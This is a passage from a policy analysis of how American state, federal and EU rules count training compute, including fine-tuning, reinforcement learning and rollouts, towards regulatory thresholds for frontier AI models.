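Rollouts seem to fall under the same provision, because they are unpublished data that earlier versions of the model generated, and the bureau treated versions of one model as a single generator. Generating them would then count if training on them exceeded 10 percent of all operations. The rule barred counting any training operation twice, so the base model's pre-training would not enter the total again. Below 10 percent, generation might still count, because another note in the rule required developers to count "all steps" of subsequent training, which could include generation at any scale.

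### Further training of published models

The AI Diffusion rule did not restrict published weights. The bureau knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. It also recognised that users of open models often need to fine-tune them, so it allowed some further training before requiring a licence.

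Under the control list entry, a model derived from published weights stayed exempt unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. In its explanation of the rule, however, the bureau gave the fixed figure as 2 × 10^25.

The text is also unclear about what the 25 percent refers to. The definition of operations includes later training, which suggests the new total. But the control only matters once that total reaches 10^26, and a quarter of any such total is at least 2.5 × 10^25, so the fixed figure would never have any effect. The provision makes more sense if the percentage refers to the base model's compute, because the fixed figure then applies to base models below 10^26 and the percentage to larger ones.

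| Published base model | Additional training | Total | Licence needed for unpublished weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | No, the total is below 10^26 |
| 8 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 1.02 × 10^26 | No with the control list's figure, yes with the figure in the explanation |
| 8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 | No, the allowance is 5 × 10^25 |

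The table leaves out another exemption, for closed models trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published model. That exemption would have raised the effective threshold as open models improved. The table's figures also depend on the percentage referring to the base model. If it does, a company could add 4 × 10^25 operations to a very large open model without a licence, while another would need one after adding fewer to a smaller model. The allowance suited the bureau's aim of keeping valuable closed weights from adversaries. Anyone could already download the large open model, so restricting a moderately improved version would have achieved less.

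### What ended with the revocation

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended its reporting requirements, including the interim thresholds for models and clusters. Commerce had proposed a regulation to carry out the order, so the proposal lost its purpose too. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, listed the proposal as not yet final in November 2024. The revocation withdrew the instruction to use the Defense Production Act for AI reporting, but it did not change the Act, which provided the legal power to collect the information.

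The AI Diffusion rule did not end with the order because its legal basis was export-control law. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the bureau then told its officers not to enforce the rule and announced a formal rescission and a replacement. The rule's method for counting later training, the most detailed American one, was therefore never tested in practice.

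The Treasury Department's outbound investment rule, which restricts some American investments in Chinese technology companies, also uses training-compute thresholds and appears to remain in force. It regulates investors and does not require American developers to report their own training runs.

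## California's SB 1047: a separate threshold for fine-tuning

The executive order had no rule for later training, but California's SB 1047 set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later, so no company had to apply its counting rule.

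### Two ways to become a covered model

The final text of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), imposed duties on developers of "covered models". A developer could create a covered model by training a model with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or by fine-tuning an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Developers would estimate the cost themselves, using the average market price of cloud computing when the training or fine-tuning began.

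This is a fixed-increment rule. If a company spends $28 million and 4 × 10^25 operations fine-tuning a covered model, the result is a new covered model, whether the base model took 2 × 10^26 or 2 × 10^27 operations to train.

A model had to pass both the compute test and the cost test, so the harder one set the real threshold. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, a newly trained model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 to be covered. Fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $21 million, so there the compute test was the harder one. Falling prices would have changed this:

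| Price of 10^26 operations | Effective training threshold | Effective fine-tuning threshold | Fine-tuning threshold relative to training threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 30% |
| $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 21% |
| $33 million | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 10% |
| $20 million | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 10% |

Legislators added the $100 million test in June 2024. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi objected that the test made the 10^26 figure practically irrelevant and that the bill would now weaken over time. He still expected the largest models to cost far more than $100 million.

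An operation usually costs more in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, so a reinforcement-learning run would have passed the $10 million threshold with fewer operations, if it counted as fine-tuning.

### Is reinforcement learning fine-tuning?

The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a trained covered model, or of a derivative of one, "by exposing it to additional data". Training on existing examples and continued pre-training on new text clearly qualify. Whether reinforcement learning qualifies is less clear, because the model generates most of the text it learns from.

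The definition sets no condition on who or what produced the data. The problems and the scores come from outside the model, and the rollouts were not in its earlier training data. However, "exposing" a model to data could be read to imply that the data already exists.

A better argument for including reinforcement learning is that the bill left the original developer responsible for a model after any "post-training modification" unrelated to fine-tuning. That term covered any change to a model's capabilities, including giving it tools or removing its safeguards. The legislators can hardly have wanted the original developer to stay responsible however much reinforcement learning another company did, so a court would probably have treated reinforcement learning as fine-tuning.

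The bill was less clear about which operations would have counted. It referred only to fine-tuning "using a quantity of computing power" and did not mention generating or scoring rollouts. In the earlier example, adding generation, a reference model and grading to the weight updates raised the total by a factor of about 2.7. With the same proportions, a developer that counted only weight updates could report 1.2 × 10^25 operations for a run whose full total, 3.2 × 10^25, was over the threshold.

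### Who answers for a modified model

Below the fine-tuning threshold, a modified model was normally a "covered model derivative". The final text listed four kinds:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million
- a copy combined with other software

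Many finished products would count as copies combined with other software. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), a post by an AI developer, points out that ChatGPT is an application built on a model (GPT-4o at the time), not a model itself.

The classification determined who was responsible. The developer of a covered model had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. A company that made a derivative had no such duties unless its fine-tuning passed both tests. In that case, it counted as a developer and had to put all the bill's safeguards in place before the fine-tuning began.

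Even then, the original developer still had some responsibility. Its safety protocol had to explain how its tests addressed the possibility that someone could use the model to create another covered model capable of critical harm. The developer therefore had to consider very large fine-tuning projects before training.

The wording for fine-tuned copies appears to contain a drafting mistake. It requires the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million, so a copy fine-tuned for $1 million would not be a covered model, and it would be a derivative only if it were combined with other software. Read literally, this would free the original developer from responsibility for almost all ordinary fine-tuning.

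Supporters of the bill understood it differently. thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* treats the original developer as still responsible when someone fine-tunes a model for less than $10 million. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. The bill also required courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes, which might have been enough for them to apply the intended meaning.

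### From a quarter of the original compute to a fixed number

Early versions of SB 1047 set no limit on how much fine-tuning a model could receive and still count as a derivative. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the March 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and others expected to perform similarly. It defined a derivative as any modified or unmodified copy of a model, excluding only an "entirely independently trained" model. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* explained that all requirements fell on the original developer, so a company working on a derivative had no obligations. The post suggested that "derivative" would probably mean in practice that someone else had used most of the compute, but it asked for a clearer definition.

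The amendments of 5 June added a relative-increment rule, under which a model stopped being a derivative if someone fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the compute used to train the original. The amendments also required a developer that let others fine-tune its model to give them enough information to work out whether they had exceeded 25 percent.

Under the 25 percent rule, a model fine-tuned with enough compute was no longer a derivative, but that did not make it a covered model. Coverage still depended on whether the model was "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, and it was unclear whether the original developer's compute counted towards that total.

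The fixed figure followed within two weeks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, included amendments under which using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model would create a new covered model. The California Legislature's 3 July version kept this figure and still had no cost test for fine-tuning. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) also described fine-tuned derivatives by compute alone. The $10 million test and the apparent drafting mistake were in the California Legislature's text as amended on 22 August.

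The committee did not explain why it preferred a fixed number to a percentage. The two rules give the same limit for a base model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. For a base model trained with 10^27 operations, the percentage rule would have left the original developer responsible until someone added 2.5 × 10^26 operations. The fixed rule shifted responsibility at 3 × 10^25, which is 3 percent of the base model's compute.

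A fixed number is also easier for the fine-tuner to apply, since the fine-tuner needs to know only whether the base model is covered, not how much compute was used to train it. The final text therefore dropped the duty to share the amount of compute. But if training a base model took close to 10^26 operations or cost close to $100 million, and its developer published neither figure, another company could still have been unsure whether the fine-tuning threshold applied.

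### The dispute over open models

Developers who publish their weights cannot control what others do with them, so they had the most to lose from being held responsible for derivative models. According to thezvi, the biggest fault of the early text was that a company releasing weights might be liable for unrelated models that others later trained on top of them, so he welcomed the 25 percent rule. If someone else adds less than a quarter of the compute, he reasoned, the original developer has done most of the work and should still answer for the result. He did not think that just any fine-tuning should end that responsibility, because anyone can easily undo the safety precautions in an open model.

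The Assembly committee doubted that the original developer could keep a model safe against all fine-tuning up to the limit of 3 × 10^25, which is nearly a third of the compute needed to train the smallest covered model. The committee cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and compared them with OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning samples, or about 200,000 tokens. That is one token of fine-tuning for every 65 million tokens of original training.

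Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour without giving it a dangerous new ability, so the comparison proves less than it appears to. It does show that a compute threshold can't separate harmless from harmful fine-tuning, because removing a safeguard may take almost no compute. The threshold in SB 1047 makes more sense as a way to divide responsibility between the company that trained the original model and the company that fine-tuned it.

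The California Chamber of Commerce objected to the shutdown requirement in particular. It argued that developers would have to build a shutdown capability into their models and might be liable for uses they could not control, which would discourage them from releasing weights. In its view, liability should rest with the user who intends the harm.

In response, the committee limited the duty to shut down derivatives to those the developer controls. It explained that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model. According to the supporters' summary, developers would not have to shut down copies of published weights held by others. The summary also describes reasonable care as a common legal standard, and adds that judges would often ask whether a malicious user could have caused the harm without the developer's actions.

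This answers the objection about shutdown but only part of the one about liability. A developer still could not release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm. The developer of an open model would therefore have to judge, before release, what other people could do with up to 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning.

### Uncovered base models and repeated runs

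The fine-tuning threshold applied only when the base model was already covered. If a company started from a model below 10^26 operations, the threshold did not apply, however much training the company added. The modified model could then be covered only if it met the 10^26 threshold for training, which depended on whether the earlier and later compute counted together.

The structure of the bill suggests that the compute used to train the original model did not count towards a fine-tuned copy's total. If it did, every fine-tuned copy of a covered model would exceed 10^26 operations, and a separate fine-tuning threshold would be pointless. The bill also called the 10^26 figure the "initial compute threshold", but it did not define where initial training ends. The final version left out the June version's definition of fine-tuning as training after a model "has finished its initial training".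 If a developer pre-trains a model and continues with reinforcement learning before releasing it, both stages could arguably be part of its initial training and count towards 10^26.

The bill also did not specify whether to add up the compute from successive rounds of fine-tuning. Its wording on derivatives refers to a copy that "has been fine-tuned using a quantity of computing power", which could mean all the fine-tuning the copy has received. But the cost test uses the market price "at the start of fine-tuning", which fits a single run better than several spread over a year. Pistillo and Villalobos avoided this problem in their 15 percent proposal by counting all the rounds together.

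The bill also did not say whether a company that fine-tunes a model another company has already fine-tuned must count the first company's compute. Its definition of a developer included someone who fine-tunes a covered model derivative above the threshold, so the legislators expected companies to modify models that others had already modified. One provision allowed courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability. That might have discouraged a developer from splitting its fine-tuning among subsidiaries, but it would not have applied to unrelated companies or to one company that fine-tunes a model several times.

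### Revising the thresholds, and the veto

SB 1047 would have required California's Government Operations Agency to update both compute thresholds by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The agency would have considered how much compute had gone into models found likely to cause critical harm, similar federal thresholds, and comments from industry, academics and open-source developers. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve each change, and the original numbers would have stayed in force until the agency adopted new ones.

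Like Heim and Koessler, the Assembly committee saw reasons both to raise and to lower the thresholds, so it had proposed updating them regularly. It hoped evidence would show how much fine-tuning compute can make a safe model unsafe.

However, the agency could not change the cost tests, which severely limited its power to lower the thresholds. At $70 million for 10^26 operations, the $100 million test already exempted newly trained models below about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so lowering the training threshold would have had no effect. The agency could have lowered the fine-tuning threshold from 3 × 10^25 to about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, but because of the $10 million test, any further reduction would have required a new law.

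In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom questioned whether the state should choose which models to regulate by their cost and number of computations or by their actual risks. He argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. A year later he still signed SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 threshold but drops the separate one for fine-tuning.

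## California's SB 53: adding later training to the original run

SB 53 counts later training towards the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the original run. This rule is in one sentence of California's Business and Professions Code, which settles several questions that SB 1047 left open. The law is much less clear about who has duties when two companies have trained the same model.

### The counting clause

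The law's definitions are in section 22757.11, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces. Subdivision (i)(1) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is a general-purpose model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Because integer operations count, a developer can't stay below the threshold by training in integer arithmetic.

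Under subdivision (i)(2), the total must include compute from "the original training run" and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". In the earlier example of 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the sum is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise reads the clause as covering "cumulative compute".

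The word "any" rules out a minimum size like the 15 percent that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed. This adds little work in practice, because a small fine-tuning job can only matter for a model just below the threshold. The law also sets no time limit. If OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, as SemiAnalysis claims, each new model's total would include GPT-4o's pre-training and all the training that led from it to that model.

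Legislators also named reinforcement learning separately, which avoids the question SB 1047 would have raised of whether it is a kind of fine-tuning. The base model can be any foundation model, so unlike SB 1047's separate limit, the clause also covers a smaller model whose total training compute passes 10^26 operations through later training.

The clause does not address the case where a developer makes several versions of one model. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, then uses another 8 × 10^24 to train a version for programming and the same amount to train one for medicine. The developer has used 1.06 × 10^26 operations in total, but only 9.8 × 10^25 went into each version. Since the threshold applies to "a foundation model", the two versions probably count separately, in which case neither is a frontier model.

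### Whose compute counts

SB 53 places its duties on frontier developers. Subdivision (h) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold.

Because the law counts compute that a developer intends to use, planned post-training counts from the start. A company that begins an 8 × 10^25 pre-training run and already plans 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning is a frontier developer on the first day. If it decides to add the reinforcement learning a year later, it becomes a frontier developer only then. An outsider would find it hard to prove when the company made that decision.

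The law is harder to apply when a company adds a little training to someone else's very large model. Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^22. The new version is a frontier model, since its total includes the original run. But it is unclear whether the company is a frontier developer, because that depends on whether the original developer's compute counts as the company's own.

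Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post from shortly before the bill passed, argues that a company that customises another developer's model has no obligations, because subdivision (h) requires the person who trains the model to be the one who used the 10^26 operations. A reader objected in the comments that subdivision (i)(2) adds "the original training run" to the total, and asked why a company doing the fine-tuning could leave that run out.

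The objection has some force because subdivision (h) refers to "the technical specifications found in subdivision (i)", and the instruction to add the original run is one of them. But subdivision (i) measures the training a model has received, while subdivision (h) concerns the compute a person has used, and a company that used 10^22 operations has not used 10^26 in any ordinary sense.

The words "intends to use" in the last part of subdivision (h) are needed for models still in training, which haven't yet received 10^26 operations. This weakens the argument that counting the original developer's compute would make that part pointless because everyone who trained a frontier model would then qualify.

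The bill's history gives better support. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for an 11 September hearing, describes the bill's main targets as developers who "harness an extraordinarily high amount of compute power" and earn over $500 million a year. Another analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53*, quotes a statement that the bill applies only to companies that have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP.

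The practical consequences also support this reading. Out of Control cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. If everyone who fine-tunes a model had to count the original run, any of these companies could become a "large frontier developer" by fine-tuning a published frontier model for an afternoon, and would then have to write a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If legislators had wanted that result, they would probably have said so explicitly.

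Law firms mostly agree that later training counts, but few discuss who has to do it. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) refers to modifications "applied to the model" without specifying who applies them. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) advises companies that "substantially modify" large models to make SB 53 a near-term priority, which is sensible but doesn't settle whether the law applies to them. Jeffrey R. Glassman's *California's SB 53*, on the website of the law firm ECJ, gives the law the broadest scope, applying it to any company above the revenue limit that "trains, fine-tunes, or deploys a frontier model". Deployment alone can't be enough, because subdivision (h) requires a person to have trained a model or started training one.

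The table shows what depends on the answer when company B further trains company A's model.

| A's training | B's further training | Is B's version a frontier model? | Is B a frontier developer if only its own compute counts? | Is B a frontier developer if A's compute counts too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 10^22 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
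| 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | No | No | No |

If only a company's own compute counts, which seems the better reading, the second row describes a frontier model with no frontier developer. The model's training took 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, but neither company used 10^26. This could happen even within one corporate group, because SB 53 adds affiliated companies' revenues together when deciding whether a developer is large but has no similar provision for their compute.

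Specialising a model might also take it outside the definition of a frontier model, which has to be "designed for generality of output". A company could argue that a version trained only to write radiology reports no longer qualifies, however much compute went into the base model.

### What the clause leaves developers to decide

SB 53 names the stages of training that count but doesn't list the operations within each stage. The EU's guidelines are more detailed on this point.

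For reinforcement learning, the total must include "computing for" that stage. The most natural reading covers generating and scoring rollouts, since reinforcement learning requires both, but a developer could still argue that only weight updates train the model. In the earlier worked example, reinforcement learning came to 25 percent of pre-training compute when only weight updates counted and 67 percent when rollout generation and scoring counted too. With those proportions, whether rollouts count would determine whether a model crosses the law's threshold if its pre-training took between 6 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 operations.

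It is less clear whether SB 53 counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. If another model wrote the training text months earlier, producing it looks more like preparation than part of "the original training run". The AI Diffusion rule had a special provision for synthetic data, and SB 53 has none. However, "include" usually introduces an incomplete list, so a court could count operations that the clause doesn't list.

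Failed runs raise a similar difficulty. If a developer abandons a run and discards the weights, that compute probably doesn't count, because it did not train the model the developer later releases. The answer is less clear when a run fails halfway and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, since the lost work was arguably part of the same run. Small experiments to choose the model's design seem to fall outside the clause. Leaving them out matters a good deal, because final training runs account for only a small part of developers' spending on research compute.

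The phrase "other material modifications" implies that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are material by definition, and that only other kinds of change have to be important enough to count. Continued pre-training on new text would easily qualify. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* shortens the same clause in an Illinois law to the original run and "any material modifications". A reader relying on that summary might leave out fine-tuning that seemed unimportant, although the full text covers "any" fine-tuning.

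SB 53 does not prescribe a method of estimation either. A developer can use the 6ND formula or chip-hours, and doesn't have to publish the result. The transparency report that every frontier developer must publish covers the following:

- the developer's website and a way to contact it
- the release date
- the languages and types of output the model supports
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on them

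Since compute is not on the list, an outsider who suspects that a model has passed 10^26 has no published figure to check.

### After the threshold

Once a model passes 10^26 operations, SB 53 sets no second numerical threshold for further training. A frontier developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys "a substantially modified version" of the model, but the law does not define that phrase or connect it to compute. A developer could add 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning and argue that the model behaves much as before. Another might use a ten-thousandth as much compute to remove a model's safeguards, which would be a substantial change by most standards.

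Large frontier developers set their own criteria for when a model is "substantially modified enough" to require new disclosures, and must describe them in a published frontier AI framework. Companies below $500 million in revenue don't need a framework, so they can decide case by case without publishing any criteria.

JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, recommends that companies define substantial modification in an internal policy, and names fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and structural changes as possible triggers. A company that treated every round of fine-tuning as a trigger would publish reports frequently, while one that considered only whether a model had gained new dangerous abilities might publish very few, even after extensive training.

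Out of Control raises the concern that the original developer would have to update its report whenever someone else modifies a published model, perhaps without the developer's knowledge. This is unlikely, because the duty applies "before, or concurrently with, deploying" the modified version, which most naturally means that the company deploying it must report. Still, the one-sentence clarification that the post proposed would have removed the doubt.

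The duty also applies only when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party, other than mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A developer can therefore continue reinforcement learning on a frontier model for months and use each new version internally without publishing a report. Large developers must still send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This second duty depends on those assessments, and no amount of further training triggers it by itself.

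### Who can change the definitions

The California Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after, and report its recommendations to the Legislature. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the department must consider, among other things, whether people can tell if the law applies to them, how complex that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

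Counting only a company's own compute does well on the first two criteria, because a company knows how much compute it has used. If the original developer's compute also counted, a fine-tuner would often need a figure that the original developer keeps secret. Neither approach does well on verification as long as developers don't have to publish their totals.

The department can only recommend changes. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power in response to the bill's opponents. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that SB 53 also lacks the broad rulemaking power that New York gave its regulator. Only the Legislature or a court could give a binding answer on rollouts or fine-tuners.

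### New York: from distilled models to California's wording

New York's RAISE Act initially used a different definition. The version Governor Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison of the two laws, notes that California's threshold "includes fine tuning" but gives only the number for New York's.

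That version also covered some models trained with far less compute. Distillation means training a smaller model to reproduce a larger model's abilities, using the larger model or its output. According to Mondaq's *New York’s RAISE Act*, the law applied to distilled models with "similar or equivalent capabilities" if their compute cost more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the main threshold.

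New York's method, like the AI Diffusion rule's provision on synthetic data, dealt with compute that a model's own total leaves out. It was simpler than that provision because a company needed to know only what it had spent and whether the larger model was a frontier model.

Legislators then removed the cost test and the provision on distillation to bring the law closer to California's. Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now contains California's counting clause and definition of a frontier developer almost word for word. Cooley points out that post-training could therefore push a model over the threshold even if pre-training did not, and advises companies that fine-tune frontier models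 to check whether the law applies to them.

New York may have closed part of California's gap by defining a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", a definition missing from California's section. Two affiliates that deliberately split 1.1 × 10^26 operations between them could count as one person and so as one frontier developer. The definition probably does not cover two unrelated companies that happened to train the same model one after the other.

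New York's Department of Financial Services can also adopt rules to carry out the law, so it could specify how to count rollouts without new legislation. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This is only a filing requirement, but unlike the transparency report, it applies during development, when the developer can only estimate the final compute total.

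### Illinois: the same count, a different developer

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, also copies California's counting clause. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The act uses New York's definition of a person and has a similar disclosure requirement from January 2027. Unlike the other two states' laws, it requires large developers to commission yearly independent audits from 2028.

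Its definition of a frontier developer, however, covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model, and omits California's reference to what "the person has used." This makes it easier to argue that a company fine-tuning someone else's model qualifies, because the specifications include the original run. One could still argue the opposite, since "using computing power" can describe the company's own training, but this text supports that argument less than California's does.

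Illinois legislators had tried to settle the matter. Senator Mary Edly-Allen proposed two more sentences in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May. Under the first, a company that originally trained a frontier model would not be a frontier developer "when an unaffiliated person creates a modified or derivative version". Under the second, the unaffiliated person would be a frontier developer if they met the definition "with respect to that modified or derivative version".

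Two days later she filed another amendment that deleted both sentences, without giving a reason. Drafting problems might explain the deletion. Read literally, the first sentence would have exempted a developer from the whole act as soon as anyone modified its model, when the aim was presumably to free it from responsibility for the modified version. The second sentence referred back to the same definition, so it still didn't settle whether the original developer's compute counted towards the newcomer's total. The enacted law contains neither sentence, so a company that fine-tunes a frontier model in Illinois has to work out its position from the shorter definition alone.

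## The EU AI Act: what goes into a model's cumulative compute

Like California, the EU adds the compute used in later training to that of the original run. The European Commission has also published a list of which operations belong in the total, which resolves some questions that SB 53 leaves to developers, such as whether to count compute used to produce discarded training data. The Commission doesn't mention reinforcement learning in the list, so developers have to work out for themselves how to treat it.

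### The Act, its recital and the guidelines

Article 51(2) of the AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Digital Omnibus had not amended this wording as of 27 July 2026, according to *Article 51* on the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site.

The article doesn't define "cumulative", but recital 111 explains what the total includes. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law but create no duties of their own. As quoted in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, the total covers compute used for whatever a developer does to make the model more capable "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data for training.

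The details are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission published them on 18 July 2025 as a draft and planned to adopt them formally after translation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). They are now available in all 24 official EU languages.

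The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still seem to be the current edition. Their download page has the original date and lists no later version. A law firm's update, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), gives two dates in 2026 for the Commission issuing guidelines on these models, 28 April and 18 July. But it describes no change in how to count compute, and its summary closely follows the wording of a Commission web page about the 2025 guidelines.

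The July 2025 text mistakenly refers readers to paragraphs 115 and 116 for the meaning of training compute, but the explanation is in paragraphs 118 and 119.

### Two meanings of "training compute"

For an ordinary general-purpose model, training compute means the operations "directly contributing to parameter updates", that is, to adjusting the weights. For a model with systemic risk, or one whose provider is checking whether it has systemic risk, training compute means the cumulative amount, which includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

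In the earlier worked example, the developer used 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, generated 5 trillion tokens of rollouts and trained on half of them. The total is 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP if only weight updates count, and 3.0 × 10^24 if rollout generation, a reference model and a grader also count. The developer would compare the smaller total with the threshold of 10^23 for general-purpose models and the larger one with the threshold of 10^25.

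This model is far from both thresholds, so the choice of count has no effect. But a smaller model with the same proportions and 7 × 10^22 FLOP of pre-training would total about 8.8 × 10^22 FLOP on the narrow count and 1.2 × 10^23 on the broad one. The guidelines use the narrow count, which puts the smaller model below the lower threshold. A simple count suits this threshold because many small developers have to check for themselves whether they meet it.

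In its answers to common questions, the Commission's AI Act Service Desk blurs the distinction by describing the lower threshold as 10^23 operations "of cumulative compute", which would suggest the broad count. The guidelines are probably the better authority, since they define the two meanings explicitly. In any case, the lower threshold is only indicative.

### What the cumulative total includes

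The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". It gives examples of what to include and exclude, but considered a complete list impossible because training methods change too quickly.

| Compute | Counts towards the cumulative total? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates at any stage of training | Yes | Includes fine-tuning |
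| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes | If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count |
| Training weights that the developer merges, averages or uses as a starting point | Yes | The earlier training counts towards the new model |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No | Only if their purpose is purely diagnostic |
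| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No | They improve the model only through what people learn from them |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No | Generating private data with the parent still counts |
| Training reward models, which score rollouts, and value functions, which predict scores | No | Running them is a separate question |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | No | The software repeats a calculation it has already done |

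The Commission doesn't count the operations used to recompute activations, the intermediate results a model produces while processing text. Training software uses activations again when it updates the weights, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so it can discard some and recompute them later. Recomputing all of them would add about two operations per parameter to the usual six for each token, an increase of a third. Excluding these operations means that a developer whose chips have little memory doesn't get a higher total for the same training.

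The rule on merged weights could lead to double counting when the merged models share a base. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two versions with another 1.5 × 10^24 each, and averages their weights. Each version has received 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total. Adding these figures gives 1.5 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, but it counts the base run twice. Counting it once gives 9 × 10^24, which is under the threshold. The lower figure makes more sense because the developer performed the base run only once, but the guidelines, unlike the AI Diffusion rule, do not explicitly ban counting an operation twice.

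The exclusion for distillation matters more. A developer could train an internal model with 10^27 FLOP, use 10^24 to generate private training data from it, and train a smaller model on that data with 7 × 10^24. The smaller model's total would be 8 × 10^24, below the threshold, although its training data came from a model trained with a hundred times the threshold amount. The AI Diffusion rule would have counted the internal model's training compute if that model's weights were unpublished and enough of the smaller model's training used its data. The Commission could still designate the smaller model as having systemic risk, but it would have to base that decision on the model's capabilities or impact, not the compute threshold.

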